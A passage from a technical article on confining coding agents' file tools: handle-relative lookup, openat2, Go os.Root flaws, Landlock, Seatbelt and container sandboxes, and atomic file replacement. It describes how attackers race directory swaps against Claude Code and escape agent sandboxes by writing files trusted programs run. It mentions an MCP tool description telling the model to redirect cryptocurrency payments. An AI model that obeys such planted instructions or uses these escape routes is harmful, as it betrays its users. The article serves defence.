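Dean and Hu's defence repeats the pair of calls *k* more times and confirms that every `open` reached the same file as the first. To get the secret file, the attacker now has to show the harmless file to every `access` and the secret one to every `open`. That means changing the link between each call and the next. There are *k* + 1 calls of each kind, so there are 2*k* + 1 gaps, and the attacker has to win a race in every one. If the chance of winning a single race is *p*, and the races are independent, the chance of winning them all is

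*p*^(2*k* + 1)

With *k* = 7, that makes 15 races:

| Chance of winning one race | Chance of winning all 15 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000,000,000,000,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 32,768 |
| 99% | 86% |
| 99.9% | 98.5% |

In the first two rows, repeating a few quick calls cuts the attacker's chance of success from even to very low, although an attacker who can run the program thousands of times may still get through eventually. With a coding agent, there would be far fewer attempts because each one needs another edit. The last two rows show that repetition hardly helps if the attacker can make winning each race nearly certain.

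Nikita Borisov, Rob Johnson and colleagues did that a year later, in a paper with the same main title. They slowed the lookups by making the attacker's path run through so many nested directories that the kernel had to fetch some of them from disk while the program waited. Because the system records when something was last read, the attacker could tell that a lookup had begun and had plenty of time to change the link before the next call. The attack succeeded with very high probability. They also broke a stronger version of the defence that made its calls in a random order, and concluded that privileged programs should never use `access` for this purpose.

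Their attack works because the attacker controls part of the directory tree and can therefore influence how long each lookup takes. An attacker has the same advantage when a coding agent works in an untrusted repository. In CodeAnt's case, the attacker didn't need to slow anything down, because they could tell the second check was over when Claude Code's new directory appeared.

A second check also leaves a gap before the file is used. Jha accepts a recheck just before the final write as an extra precaution but warns that an attacker can still race it. A recheck does help against accidents. If one tool call moves a directory while a parallel call is writing to it, a recheck will usually detect the move, because nobody is timing it to fall after the last check.

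Repetition therefore narrows the gap without closing it. Dean and Hu had proved that no portable program could close it with certainty using the system calls of the time, so they settled for a probabilistic defense. A reliable fix required looking up files relative to an open directory handle, and Linux added the calls for this in 2006.

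## Opening files from a directory handle

The basic Unix call for handle-relative lookup is `openat`, which takes a directory handle and a name and opens that name inside the directory.

`openat` alone does not confine a program to a directory, because it accepts absolute paths, follows links out of the directory and lets `..` climb above it, according to Go's proposal for safer file functions. A program gets that protection by passing `openat` one path component at a time.

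### The walk, step by step

1. Open the root once, before any untrusted code runs, and keep the handle. The tool never uses the root's full path again.
2. Split the requested path into components. Refuse an empty path or an absolute one.
3. Open the first component relative to the root's handle, with the `O_NOFOLLOW` flag. Open the next component relative to the handle this returns, and so on, keeping a list of the handles.
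4. If a component turns out to be a link, either refuse it or resolve it by hand. To resolve it, read the path stored in the link, refuse it if it is absolute, and put its components in place of the link's name. Count the links and give up after a fixed number.
5. At a `..`, go back to the previous handle in the list. If the current directory is the root, refuse.
6. When only the last component is left, carry out the operation relative to its parent's handle. If that opens a file, read or write only through the file's handle.

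`O_NOFOLLOW` covers only the last component of a path, but here each call gets a path with just one component, so the flag protects all of them. For `notes/today.txt` the calls look like this:

```
root  = open("/work/app", directory)            # once, at start-up
notes = openat(root, "notes", directory, no-follow)
file  = openat(notes, "today.txt", write, no-follow)
write(file, new text)
```

Another process may change a link while the tool reads it in step 4. This does no harm, because the tool treats whatever text it gets as untrusted and resolves it as a path under the same rules.

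### A directory swapped midway

Suppose another process again replaces `notes` with a link to `/work/app_secrets` while the tool is working. The result depends on when it does so:

| Moment of the swap | Result |
|---|---|
| Before the tool opens `notes` | The call finds a link and fails. If the tool resolves links by hand, it finds an absolute path and refuses. |
| After the tool opens `notes`, before it opens `today.txt` | The handle still refers to the original directory, so the tool writes there. |
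| After the tool opens `today.txt` | The tool writes to the file it has open. |

The secrets directory is safe in every case, but the new text may end up somewhere unexpected. To put a link at `notes`, the other process first has to move the real directory. If it renamed the directory to `notes.old`, the tool has written to `notes.old/today.txt`, and the agent will not find its edit at `notes/today.txt`.

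The other process could even move the real directory out of the root, and the handle would still refer to it. A sandboxed process can move the directory only to places where it can already write, so the move gives it no new access.

Step 5 is needed because of parent directories. Suppose `notes` contains a directory `old`, and the request is `notes/old/../../app_secrets/key.txt`. Normally the two `..` components lead back to the root, so the path refers to a file inside it. But if another process moves `old` up one level while the lookup is inside it, the first `..` leads to `/work/app` and the second to `/work`. The rest of the path then leads to the real key, even though no link is involved. Neil lists this kind of move alongside link swaps as a race that programs have to defend against. A tool that goes back through its own list of handles isn't affected, because it doesn't rely on the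 kernel for the current location of `old`.

### openat2 on Linux

Linux 5.6 added `openat2`, a call that resolves the whole path inside the kernel. According to its manual page, *openat2(2)*, the caller passes a directory handle, a path and flags that govern how the kernel resolves every component. Two of the flags keep the lookup inside the directory. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` makes the lookup fail if any part of it leaves the directory, while `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` makes the kernel treat the directory as `/`, so the lookup can't go above it.

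With the handle open on `/work/app`, they compare as follows:

| Requested path | `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` |
|---|---|---|
| `notes/today.txt` | Opens it | Opens it |
| `../app_secrets/key.txt` | Refuses | Looks for `/work/app/app_secrets/key.txt` |
| `/etc/hosts` | Refuses | Looks for `/work/app/etc/hosts` |
| A link to `/work/app/notes` | Refuses | Looks for `/work/app/work/app/notes` |
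| A relative link that stays inside | Follows it | Follows it |

`RESOLVE_BENEATH` is the better choice for most agents because a path that leads outside the directory produces an error, which lets the model correct it. `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` silently reinterprets such a path as one inside the directory. That suits a program that handles a container's files from outside, where an absolute link to `/etc/hosts` should resolve to the container's own copy.

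The refusal in the fourth row may annoy some users, because the link's target is inside the root and a canonical-path check would accept it. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` refuses every absolute link. It also refuses `../app/notes/today.txt`, which leaves the root and then re-enters it.

Three more flags refuse particular things along the path:

- `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` refuses symbolic links in every component.
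- `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` refuses the magic links in `/proc`, which can lead from inside a container to an object outside it. Both boundary flags currently block these links as well, but the manual warns that this may change and advises callers to set the flag explicitly.
- `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` refuses to cross a mount point, including a bind mount.

Links and bind mounts are common in ordinary setups, so the manual recommends letting users turn off the first and last of these flags unless the program needs them for a specific security purpose.

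The kernel must also handle directories that move during a lookup. It normally stops `..` at the boundary by checking whether the current directory is the starting one. If someone has moved the current directory outside the boundary, the lookup can keep climbing without reaching the starting directory. According to kernel documentation in a commit by Axboe, the kernel keeps a lock that records renames, and if a rename happens during a lookup that contains `..`, the call fails with `EAGAIN`.

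That error means only that the kernel could not rule out an escape, since a harmless rename can also trigger it. The tool can retry a few times and then refuse. An actual escape gives `EXDEV`, and a forbidden link gives `ELOOP`. The tool must not respond to any of these errors by opening the path normally. That would repeat the mistake in Anthropic's Filesystem server, whose error branch approved a path that the check had just rejected. If the kernel is too old for `openat2`, the tool should fall back to the step-by-step walk.

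`openat2` also returns an error if it doesn't recognise a flag. The older `openat` ignores such flags, so a program can ask for a protection and not get it.

### FreeBSD, macOS and Windows

The closest equivalent is FreeBSD's `O_RESOLVE_BENEATH` flag, introduced in FreeBSD 13. According to *openat2(2)*, it now works the same way as the Linux flag. It replaced `O_BENEATH`, which had inspired the Linux design but had a bug that made it effectively insecure. Code written for `O_BENEATH` needs changing.

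On macOS, opening a file with `O_NOFOLLOW_ANY` fails if any component of the path is a symbolic link. The flag doesn't confine the path to a directory, so the tool still has to reject absolute paths and handle `..` itself. A tool that needs to allow some links can use the step-by-step walk, since macOS has `openat`.

Windows programs can open a file relative to a directory handle by passing the handle to `NtCreateFile`, a lower-level call than the usual one for opening files. In Go's Windows version, unlike on Unix, an open handle to the root directory prevents anyone from renaming or deleting that directory until the program closes the handle.

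### Creating, moving, deleting and changing permissions

`openat2` can only open or create a file. A tool that opens files safely but deletes them by path is still vulnerable, because it can delete a file of the same name elsewhere if the parent directory is swapped. OpenClaw's race conditions followed this pattern, with some operations secured and others not.

To create, delete or move something safely, a tool can open the parent directory through a safe lookup, then pass the parent's handle and the last path component to the call for that operation. On Unix, `mkdirat` creates a directory, `unlinkat` deletes a name and `renameat` moves one. A move needs parent handles for both the source and the destination, because either path could lead outside the allowed directory. To create several missing directories, the tool creates each one, opens it and continues from its handle. To delete a tree,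 it must open each subdirectory just as safely, because another process could replace one with a link after the tool has listed it.

Changing permissions can make a private file outside the root readable by everyone. The safest way is to open the file first and change its permissions through the handle.

Go's `Root.Symlink` creates a symbolic link inside the root but does not validate its target, which may be outside (Go, 2024). Go's own `Root` functions will not follow such a link out of the root, but another tool might, as with the planted link in CVE-2026-39861. An agent that lets the model create links should therefore check their targets too.

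A directory handle cannot make status queries fully safe. Checking whether a file exists or how large it is only describes whatever had that name at that moment. The README for OpenClaw's fs-safe library warns that its `stat()`, `exists()` and `list()` functions stay within the root but cannot guarantee that a later operation will act on the same file. A tool that refuses files over a size limit should open the file, get its size through the file handle and then read from that same handle. It should also limit the number of bytes it reads, because the file can grow after the size check.

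### Libraries that do the walk

Few developers need to write this code themselves. Since version 1.24, Go has provided `os.Root`, an object that holds the root's handle and has methods for working on files beneath it. The methods follow relative links that stay inside the root but reject all absolute links. They allow at most eight links in a path, while Linux normally allows 40. Neil suggests using `os.Root` wherever a program would otherwise join a fixed directory to a file name supplied from outside the program.

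The Rust library cap-std, from the Bytecode Alliance (an industry group that works on WebAssembly), is built around a similar object called `Dir`. On Windows, cap-std used to block device names such as `COM1` but miss the variants with a superscript digit. Its maintainers fixed this gap in 2024.

*filepath-securejoin*, a Go library that grew out of container software, illustrates the shift from path strings to handles. Its original function, `SecureJoin`, resolves all the links in a path and returns a safe path as a string. The README now calls this function "fundamentally unsafe" if an attacker can change the directories before the caller uses the string. The replacement, `OpenInRoot`, returns a handle that cannot read or write until the program calls `Reopen`, so that the program can first check what it has opened. `MkdirAllHandle` returns a handle to the directory it has just created,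 so the program doesn't have to look it up again. The README recommends moving to libpathrs, a fuller library for the same purpose, once that has a stable release.

| Library | Operations | Symbolic links | Platforms | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go `os.Root` | In 1.24: open, create, make directories, remove, query. Added later: rename, recursive removal, links, permissions, whole-file reads and writes | Follows relative links that stay inside | Linux, macOS, other Unix systems and Windows, with weaker versions elsewhere | Under Node.js, a path check that is open to races |
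| Rust cap-std | Most of Rust's standard file operations | Follows relative links that stay inside | Linux, macOS, FreeBSD, Windows | Component-by-component walk without `openat2` |
| *filepath-securejoin*, new functions | Open, make directories | Resolves links as if the root were `/` | Linux | Less protection on older kernels |
| libpathrs | Open, create, make directories, rename, remove | Resolves links as if the root were `/` | Linux | Component-by-component walk without `openat2` |
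| fs-safe | Read, write, create, copy in, move, remove | The caller can refuse all links | Linux, macOS, Windows | Depends on the mode |

Go's `WriteFile` method stays inside the root, but it empties an existing file before writing, so it doesn't provide atomic replacement. In Go 1.24, programs had to rename files by path, which reintroduced the race. Before relying on a library, a developer should check that it covers every operation the agent offers.

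### fs-safe and its native helper

Node.js, the most common way to run JavaScript outside a browser, does not provide `openat` or its relatives. Neil explains that this is why even `os.Root` is open to races when a Go program runs on Node.js. A JavaScript agent therefore needs code in another language to walk a path safely.

OpenClaw's fs-safe library provides that code as a native helper, a small compiled component that npm and similar tools install with the library. The agent calls `root("/work/app")` once, then uses the returned object for operations such as `write("notes/today.txt", ...)`. The agent can set the link policy for the whole root and override it for a single call.

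OpenClaw documents three modes for the helper:

- `off` uses only JavaScript.
- `auto`, the default, uses the helper where it can and otherwise falls back to JavaScript for operations that have a documented fallback.
- `require` refuses any operation for which the necessary native protection is missing.

Without the helper, fs-safe still rejects `..` and absolute paths, limits the size of reads and checks the identity of files as it opens them. But two operations fail with an error instead of continuing with less protection. The first is moving a file with a guarantee that nothing at the destination will be overwritten, which is the default for `move()`. The second is reading credentials on Windows, where fs-safe needs the helper to check a file's owner and permissions through the same handle it uses to read the contents.

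The remaining operations still run, but with larger race windows. A JavaScript fallback can open a file by path, then check that it is the expected file. This works reasonably well for reads, because the library can discard the handle before returning any data. For changes, the check may come too late. OpenClaw's documentation warns that a failed identity check can report an error after a move has already taken effect.

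With `auto`, two machines with the same settings can have different protection. For example, Windows on ARM has no helper, and some installations leave out optional packages. OpenClaw treats the JavaScript checks as adequate for its normal case, in which trusted code handles untrusted path names and no attacker is changing the disk. An agent that runs untrusted build scripts alongside its file tools is outside that case and should use `require`.

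Even `require` does not make every operation available. Recursive removal through the root fails on Linux systems without `openat2` and on all Windows systems, because the library has no sufficiently safe way to do it there. The additional identity checks can also slow changes down. The helper replaced an earlier one written in Python, which OpenClaw removed in version 0.23, so an old configuration that names a Python interpreter does not affect the new helper.

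### Security flaws in os.Root

Even a well-designed library can walk a path incorrectly. Go's developers have fixed at least four ways to escape an `os.Root` directory since the feature's release.

Go 1.24.3 fixed CVE-2025-22873, the mildest of them. The flaw let a program get a handle to the root's parent directory by opening `../`, but it did not give access to the files in that directory or to directories further up.

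The next one, CVE-2026-27139, came from a single path-based call left in the code for listing directories. In the sequence described in the commit message (Go, 2026), a program opens a directory within the root and lists it, another process replaces the directory with a link, and the program then asks for details of a listed file. Go looked up those details by full path, so it could return the details of a file outside the root. This could reveal whether a file existed and how large it was, but did not allow reading or writing it, according to the announcement on the oss-sec mailing list. The fix uses `fstatat` to look up the file relative to the directory's handle.

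A permissions flaw followed in April 2026. According to OSV's *GO-2026-4864* (2026), `Root.Chmod` first checked that its target was not a link leading outside the directory, then called `fchmodat` with a flag meant to stop it from following links. Linux silently ignored the flag, so if someone put a link in place after the check, the call changed the permissions of the outside file. Neil's *internal/syscall/unix* describes the repair, which uses a system call added in Linux 6.6 that supports the flag. On older kernels, Go opens the target without following links and changes its permissions through that handle.

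The most serious of the four, CVE-2026-39822, did not require a race. Go (2026) announced on 7 July that adding a slash to the end of a path could defeat the protection on Unix. If `shortcut` was a link to a directory outside the root, `os.Root` correctly refused to open `shortcut` but opened `shortcut/`. A trailing slash makes the system resolve the name to a directory, so it follows the link despite `O_NOFOLLOW`. The developers had assumed that this flag would stop `openat` from following the link with or without the slash.

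The trailing slash meant the target had to be a directory, so an attacker could not open an outside file directly. But according to Go's commit message, an attacker might get a program to move an outside directory into the root, where its files would be accessible. The fix removes trailing slashes before the walk begins and records separately that the result must be a directory. It also adds tests that run each operation with and without `os.Root`, over many combinations of files, links and missing targets, and compare the results.

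The slash flaw is a good reason to let the kernel enforce the boundary where possible. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` applies to the whole lookup, so a link to an outside directory fails with or without a slash. Go's original version used a series of `openat` calls on Linux too, although Neil planned to adopt `openat2` later for speed.

Go 1.26.5 and 1.25.12 fixed the slash flaw. A compiled Go program contains its own copy of the standard library, so updating Go does not repair tools that are already installed. Each tool must be rebuilt with a fixed version and redistributed. That is still much easier than finding the same mistake in every tool that walks paths itself.

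### Hard links to outside files

The walk does not stop hard links to outside files, even under the strictest settings for symbolic links.

A tool can open the file, check through the handle how many names it has, and refuse it if there is more than one. fs-safe offers this as the `hardlinks: "reject"` option, but `os.Root` has no equivalent. OpenClaw recommends treating the check as an additional defence, not as proof that access is allowed. One reason is that the count can change. If another process deletes the name inside the root just after the tool opens the file, only the outside name remains, and the count drops to one.

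The check also rejects many harmless files. The package manager pnpm, for example, uses hard links to share one stored copy of a library among several projects. An agent that rejected every file with a second name could not read much of the code those projects depend on.

Whether a tool should check for hard links depends on who can create them. Git does not store them, so cloning a repository does not add any, but a TAR archive can contain them and a local process can create them. If neither is a concern, the tool can leave the check off. If the check is on, the developer can exempt a directory of installed packages from it for reads. For writes, atomic replacement avoids most of the harm, because it points the name inside the root to a new file and leaves the file outside unchanged.

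### Mount points, device files and deep paths

`os.Root` also lets a path cross mount points, so if someone has mounted a directory inside the root, such as a shared cache in a container, the agent can reach everything in it. On Linux, a tool can block this with the `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` flag. Comparing the device number of each directory is less reliable, because a bind mount from the same file system has the same number.

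Some names inside the root may not refer to ordinary files. Opening a device file can affect hardware, and opening a named pipe, which any user can create, may leave the tool waiting indefinitely for another program to send data. According to Go's documentation, `os.Root` does not prevent access to device files or the special files in `/proc`. A tool should open files in non-blocking mode to avoid the wait, then check through the handle that it has opened an ordinary file. fs-safe uses non-blocking mode for reads where the system supports it. On Linux, the limited handle that *filepath-securejoin* returns is safer because the program can inspect the object before opening it for use.

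The walk also takes more system calls than a plain `open`, which needs only one. A path with ten components needs ten calls to `openat`, plus calls to close the intermediate handles, and links and `..` can add more. Neil warns that `os.Root` can be much slower than ordinary calls on deep paths, and suggests limiting the number of components. `openat2` opens a file in one call.

The extra work is hardly noticeable in a single edit, since the agent has usually just waited seconds for the model's reply. It matters more when a tool searches a large repository, because the tool may open tens of thousands of files. The tool can avoid most of this work by opening each directory once and using that handle for all the files in it.

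## Limits set by the operating system

A library such as `os.Root` protects only the code that calls it. Even if an agent's edit tool uses it for every operation, a dependency of the tool that opens files in the ordinary way can follow a link out of the root. If the agent can also run shell commands, `cat ../app_secrets/key.txt` prints the key without calling the library.

A sandbox covers both cases because the kernel applies its rules to the whole process, whichever function or dependency tries to open the file, and to any programs the process starts. The kernel also checks the file it has actually reached as part of opening it, which leaves no gap between check and use. Salaün (2025) warns in *Landlock*, the kernel's documentation for one such mechanism, that programs enforcing these limits from outside the kernel risk race conditions and may track the system's state incorrectly.

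### Landlock on Linux

Landlock has been part of Linux since version 5.13. It lets a process restrict itself without superuser privileges. To run a project's tests under Landlock, an agent starts a child process, which does the following:

1. It creates a rule set and lists the actions that the set governs, such as reading, writing, creating and deleting files. The kernel will refuse a listed action unless a rule allows it. With one exception, it does not restrict actions missing from the list.
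2. It opens each permitted directory and adds a rule that combines the directory's handle with the allowed actions. The tests might get read and execute access to `/usr`, and read and write access to `/work/app`.
3. It gives up the ability to gain privileges by running a more privileged program.
4. It applies the rule set to itself.
5. It runs the tests.

After step 4, the process can add restrictions but never remove any, and every process it starts inherits them. The agent therefore uses a child process instead of restricting itself.

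Landlock's rules apply to directories, not to path strings. If a test replaces `notes` with a symbolic link to `/work/app_secrets`, the kernel follows the link, finds no rule that covers the target and refuses access. However, Landlock allows access if a rule covers any directory on the path used, so a process can still open an outside file through an existing hard link in the root. A sandboxed process can't add such a link, because Landlock refuses to link or move a file into a directory where the file would gain access rights.

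The 2025 documentation lists operations that Landlock cannot restrict, including querying a file's status and changing its permissions or owner. A sandboxed test could therefore still learn the key file's size, or make the file readable by everyone if the user owns it.

Other gaps depend on the kernel's version of Landlock. The first two versions could not stop a process from truncating files, so it could empty a file it had no right to write. Before version 8, according to a later revision by Salaün (2026), the rules applied only to the thread that requested them and to its children. Other threads in the same process stayed unrestricted, which matters for Go and Node.js programs, which normally run several threads. Landlock also could not restrict sockets with a path name, which programs use to talk to local services, until Salaün's *Landlock update for v7.1-rc1* (2026) added that control.

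Salaün recommends checking Landlock's version at run time and enforcing whatever the kernel supports. His sample code continues without protection if Landlock is missing. That makes sense for a program that uses Landlock as an extra precaution, but an agent that skips approval prompts because its commands are sandboxed should refuse to run those commands if Landlock is missing.

### Seatbelt on macOS

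On macOS, the `sandbox-exec` program starts a command under a Seatbelt profile, which is a list of rules in a small language. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) gives a simplified version of the profile that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, generates. For the root `/work/app` it would look like this:

```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow file-read*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/work/app"))
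(deny file-write*
  (subpath "/work/app/.git")
  (subpath "/work/app/.codex"))
(deny network*)
```

The profile denies everything by default, then allows reading anywhere and writing inside the project, except in two project directories that it makes read-only. It also blocks the network. A command run under this profile can read `/work/app_secrets/key.txt` but cannot change it.

Seatbelt profiles identify directories by path, so the agent has to turn each directory name into a correct rule. Claude Code made its mistake with asterisks in directory names at this step. When a denied path passes through a link, Claude Code also denies the real location. Because the rules use paths, they can protect a file that does not exist yet.

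A sandboxed process may also bypass its profile by sending instructions to another application. macOS programs can do this through messages called Apple Events, which Claude Code's sandbox blocks by default. Anthropic warns that allowing them lets sandboxed commands launch other applications outside the sandbox without prompting the user.

### A private view of the file tree

Linux can also give a process its own mount namespace, a private set of mounts that determines what the process finds at each path. A tool called bubblewrap can set this up without superuser privileges. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation* describes how Codex uses it:

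1. Mount the entire file tree read-only.
2. Mount each permitted directory again, this time writable.
3. Mount protected subdirectories such as `.git` again as read-only.

The order matters because each mount covers whatever was there before. Reversing the last two steps would make `.git` writable again.

With this setup, the secrets directory is visible but read-only. A container can hide it completely, because the container has its own file tree, which includes a host directory only if someone mounts it. If nobody mounts `/work/app_secrets`, a link to it inside the project points to a path that doesn't exist in the container.

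Salaün points out that namespaces were not designed for access control and lack fine-grained rules. For example, a mount is either writable or read-only, whereas Landlock can let a process edit files without letting it delete them. Protecting a missing file is also awkward, because there is nothing to mount over, so Claude Code creates an empty read-only placeholder while a command runs. If something kills the session before it can clean up, the placeholder remains and can stop the agent from saving its settings.

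Bubblewrap can't create the namespaces it needs under the default security policy in Ubuntu 24.04 and later. Inside an unprivileged container, Claude Code needs a weaker setting that exposes information about other processes. Containers also share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw may let a process escape. A virtual machine reduces this risk by running its own kernel.

### Open handles and local services

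None of these mechanisms takes away a handle that is already open. Salaün explains that Linux checks permissions when a program opens a file, not each time it reads or writes. If an agent opens the key file and then starts a sandboxed command that inherits the handle, the command can read the key. The agent should close every handle that the command does not need.

This behaviour can also be useful because it lets a trusted program open a single file and pass its handle to a sandboxed process, which then needs no access to the file's directory.

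Local services are a bigger risk, because they run outside the sandbox with their own permissions. Docker, which manages containers, accepts requests through a socket and can mount any host directory. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command with access to this socket effectively has access to the host.

### What coding agents restrict by default

Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. As of October 2026 its sandbox is off by default, and it doesn't run on native Windows. Codex normally starts with its sandbox on, in a mode called workspace-write, according to the blog post *codex sandbox agent authorization*. If the project is not under version control, it starts in read-only mode instead. The defaults compare as follows once both sandboxes are on:

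| | Claude Code | Codex in workspace-write mode |
|---|---|---|
| Writable | The working directory, a temporary directory for the user and any directories the user has added | The workspace and temporary directories |
| Readable | The entire computer, apart from certain denied directories | Everything, in Vaughan's simplified profile |
| Read-only inside the root | Settings, hooks and other files that can start programs | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` |

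Read access is broad because compilers and test runners need files from all over the system, but it also covers credentials. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so users have to name their own or turn on a setting that blocks reads from the home directory and other places with user files. Both agents restrict the network, which makes it harder for a command to send a key away. But the command can still print the key into the model's context, and another tool might pass it on from there.

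Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the built-in file tools, so it would not stop an attacker who won the parent-directory race. Local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox, as do hooks, which are commands the user has set to run at certain points. A sandbox rule against reading a file does not stop the Read tool, so the user needs a separate permission rule to block it.

Commands can also run outside the sandbox. If a required package is missing, Claude Code runs them without the sandbox unless the user has set `failIfUnavailable`. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside, and in some modes or under a matching allow rule it does so without prompting the user. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns off these retries.

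Codex users can also set narrower limits inside a writable directory. A sample profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* makes the workspace writable but denies access to `.env` files, which often hold passwords. OpenAI limits its own use of Codex to the read-only and workspace-write modes, according to its *running codex safely*. The same configuration makes all of `~/development` writable, which reduces approval prompts when work involves several projects but lets an agent fixing one project change any of the others.

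To restrict the file tools as well, a user can run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine. Anthropic notes that this also covers MCP servers and hooks, although the agent can still change any project directory the user mounts as writable. Anthropic also publishes its sandbox as a separate package and suggests using it to wrap a single MCP server.

### AgentBound: declared permissions for MCP servers

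An MCP server for maps doesn't need to read a user's SSH keys, yet it usually runs with all of the user's permissions. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each server declare the kinds of access it needs, much as Android apps do.

The declaration, called a manifest, lists general capabilities such as reading files, writing files or using the network. When the server starts, the user approves specific directories and network addresses for these capabilities. AgentBound then runs the server in its own Docker container, mounts only the approved directories and blocks other network traffic. The launch stops if there is a request for a kind of access that the manifest does not list. The server's code needs no changes.

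To see whether manifests could be generated automatically, Bühler and colleagues were able to download 296 of the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars in a public directory. A language model read each server's code and wrote its manifest. About 74% of these manifests included reading files, and 49% included writing them.

They then asked the developers of 96 servers to check the results. About three quarters did not respond and a few were still discussing the manifest, so the headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on only about 21 verdicts, 17 of them favourable.

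A more informative test compared the generated manifests with ones that two of the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, or 96.4%. That figure makes the model look more accurate than it is, because most servers need only a few capabilities and so most of the correct answers are "no". Of the 48 generated manifests, 28 matched the handwritten ones exactly. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the model left out a capability that the researchers had included. Such omissions may stop a server from working, but they don't give it extra access.

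The first security test used a server written to steal an SSH key, which it did when AgentBound was absent. With only the network blocked, the server could read the key but not send it, and with file access restricted it could not read the key.

AgentBound was also tested on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It blocked the attacks in eight and failed to block those in five. The remaining server combined several attacks, and AgentBound could stop only some of them. The attacks it failed to stop either stayed within the permitted access or did not involve system resources. For example, one server's tool description contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server, which no file or network rule prohibited.

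Containers added a few tenths of a second to a server's start-up time and less than a millisecond to each operation on average, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to reply. The tests used only a few malicious servers, and the researchers wrote or checked the manifests themselves. A user who approves access to an entire home directory would get much less protection.

### Two tools in one process

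AgentBound gives each server a separate container, but the tools within a server share permissions. Suppose a server offers a search tool that only reads and an edit tool that writes. The process needs write access for the edit tool, so a flaw in the search tool can also change files. If one process serves two projects, the sandbox has to allow both directories and can't limit a request to the project it concerns.

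The remedy is to use a separate process for each request. With Landlock, a server can set the outer limit for itself, then start a child that adds a stricter rule set before it touches any files. The child should add these rules because Landlock allows at most 16 layers of rules, and a server that added a layer to itself for every request would run out.

### Files that programs outside the sandbox trust

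A sandbox controls what a process writes, but not what other programs later do with the result. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026), a report from the company Pillar Security, describes escapes in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe.

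The main remedy is to make configuration and hook files read-only, even inside the root. Claude Code's sandbox protects its own settings, hooks and list of MCP servers, along with shell start-up files, editor settings, and Git's hooks and configuration. A user cannot exempt individual files from this list. The sandbox restricts only shell commands, so the agent's file tools need the same restrictions. Claude Code provides these through a separate list in its permission system.

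Codex's developers changed a test in the commit *feat: if .codex is a sub-folder of a writable root* so that it runs commands under the real Seatbelt profile and confirms that those commands cannot write to Codex's configuration or to a Git hook.

This protection makes `git merge` and `git checkout` fail if they need to replace a protected file, and the user then has to run the command outside the sandbox. Like any deny rule, it covers only the files on its list, and a new editor extension can add another trusted file at any time.

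Cohen and colleagues also recommend asking the user before an agent creates or changes anything that runs automatically on the host, and running helper programs under the agent's own restrictions where possible. The second measure is more reliable because it doesn't require a complete list of what runs automatically. Neither measure helps if the user runs the edited project outside the sandbox. A coding agent has to be able to edit source code, so the user needs to review the changes or keep running the project in the sandbox.

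### Using a library and a sandbox together

Even with its native helper, fs-safe is not a sandbox. OpenClaw says the helper only reduces the opportunities for races, and that the potential damage still depends on file permissions, user accounts, containers and the agent's tool policy.

A sandbox limits the harm when a library has a bug or a developer forgets to use the library. If Claude Code's Edit tool had run under the same restrictions as the project's tests, the operating system would have refused the write even after the attacker swapped the directory. A sandbox around a Go program would also have blocked access to the outside directory through the trailing-slash flaw in `os.Root`, provided the sandbox's rules did not allow that access.

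The library is still necessary because a sandbox usually has to allow access to more than the root. A file tool may need its own settings, a package cache and a temporary directory, and the kernel will let it write to any of them. Only the tool's code can apply the rule that a particular path from the model should stay inside `/work/app`. The library can also reject hard links and replace files atomically, which a sandbox doesn't do.

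Checking the path in the tool first also lets the tool report that the path is outside the root, so the model can correct it. A bare "Operation not permitted" from the kernel looks like a fault in the environment, and the model may respond by asking to run the operation without the sandbox.

On Linux, a file tool can open a handle to the root directory when it starts, add a Landlock rule for that handle and use the same handle for its lookups. The library and the kernel then enforce the same boundary, even if someone renames the directory.

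## Replacing a file in one step

Handle-relative lookup and a sandbox determine which file a tool can change. Neither one protects the file's contents while the tool is changing them.

Suppose an agent keeps its settings in `/work/app/settings.json`, and the model asks to change one value. The simplest code overwrites the file:

```
file = open("settings.json", "w")    # the file is now empty
json.dump(settings, file)            # the new text arrives in pieces
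file.close()
```

Opening a file this way truncates it at once, as described in the documentation for *safewrite*, a small Python library on PyPI. If the program crashes on the second line, the old settings are lost and the new ones are never written. A full disk or a user pressing Ctrl-C can do the same damage, and people often interrupt agents.

Another program that reads the settings file during a write may get an empty or partial file. If the file is JSON, the parser then fails, as Warlock.js' *Atomic vs non-atomic writes* notes, and the error at least makes the problem visible. A plain list of forbidden paths is more dangerous, because a partial list still loads without an error but leaves some of those paths unprotected.

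### The five steps

Atomic replacement leaves the old file alone until a complete new one is ready:

1. Create a temporary file with a unique name in the same directory as the target, in a mode that fails if the name already exists.
2. Write the new text, and check that the system accepted all of it.
3. Flush the temporary file, which means telling the system to put its data on the disk and waiting until it has. On Unix the call is `fsync`.
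4. Rename the temporary file over the target.
5. Flush the directory, because that is where the system stores the names.

With a handle to the root already open, the calls look like this:

```
temp = openat(root, "settings.json.5c1e90.tmp", write, create, fail-if-exists)
write(temp, new text)
fsync(temp)
close(temp)
renameat(root, "settings.json.5c1e90.tmp", root, "settings.json")
fsync(root)
```

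Other programs see no change to the file until the rename. According to the Linux manual page *rename(2)*, the kernel replaces an existing target atomically, so no process ever finds the name missing. If the call fails, the target is still there. A program that already has the old file open keeps reading the old version.

The temporary file has to be in the target's directory because a rename works only within one mounted file system, and `/tmp` is often a separate one.

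The flush in step 3 should use the same handle that wrote the text. Despair Labs' *fsync() after open() is an elaborate no-op* (2025) argues that a successful `fsync` covers only what a program wrote through that handle, so closing the file, reopening it and flushing it gives no guarantee about the earlier writes.

### Atomicity and durability

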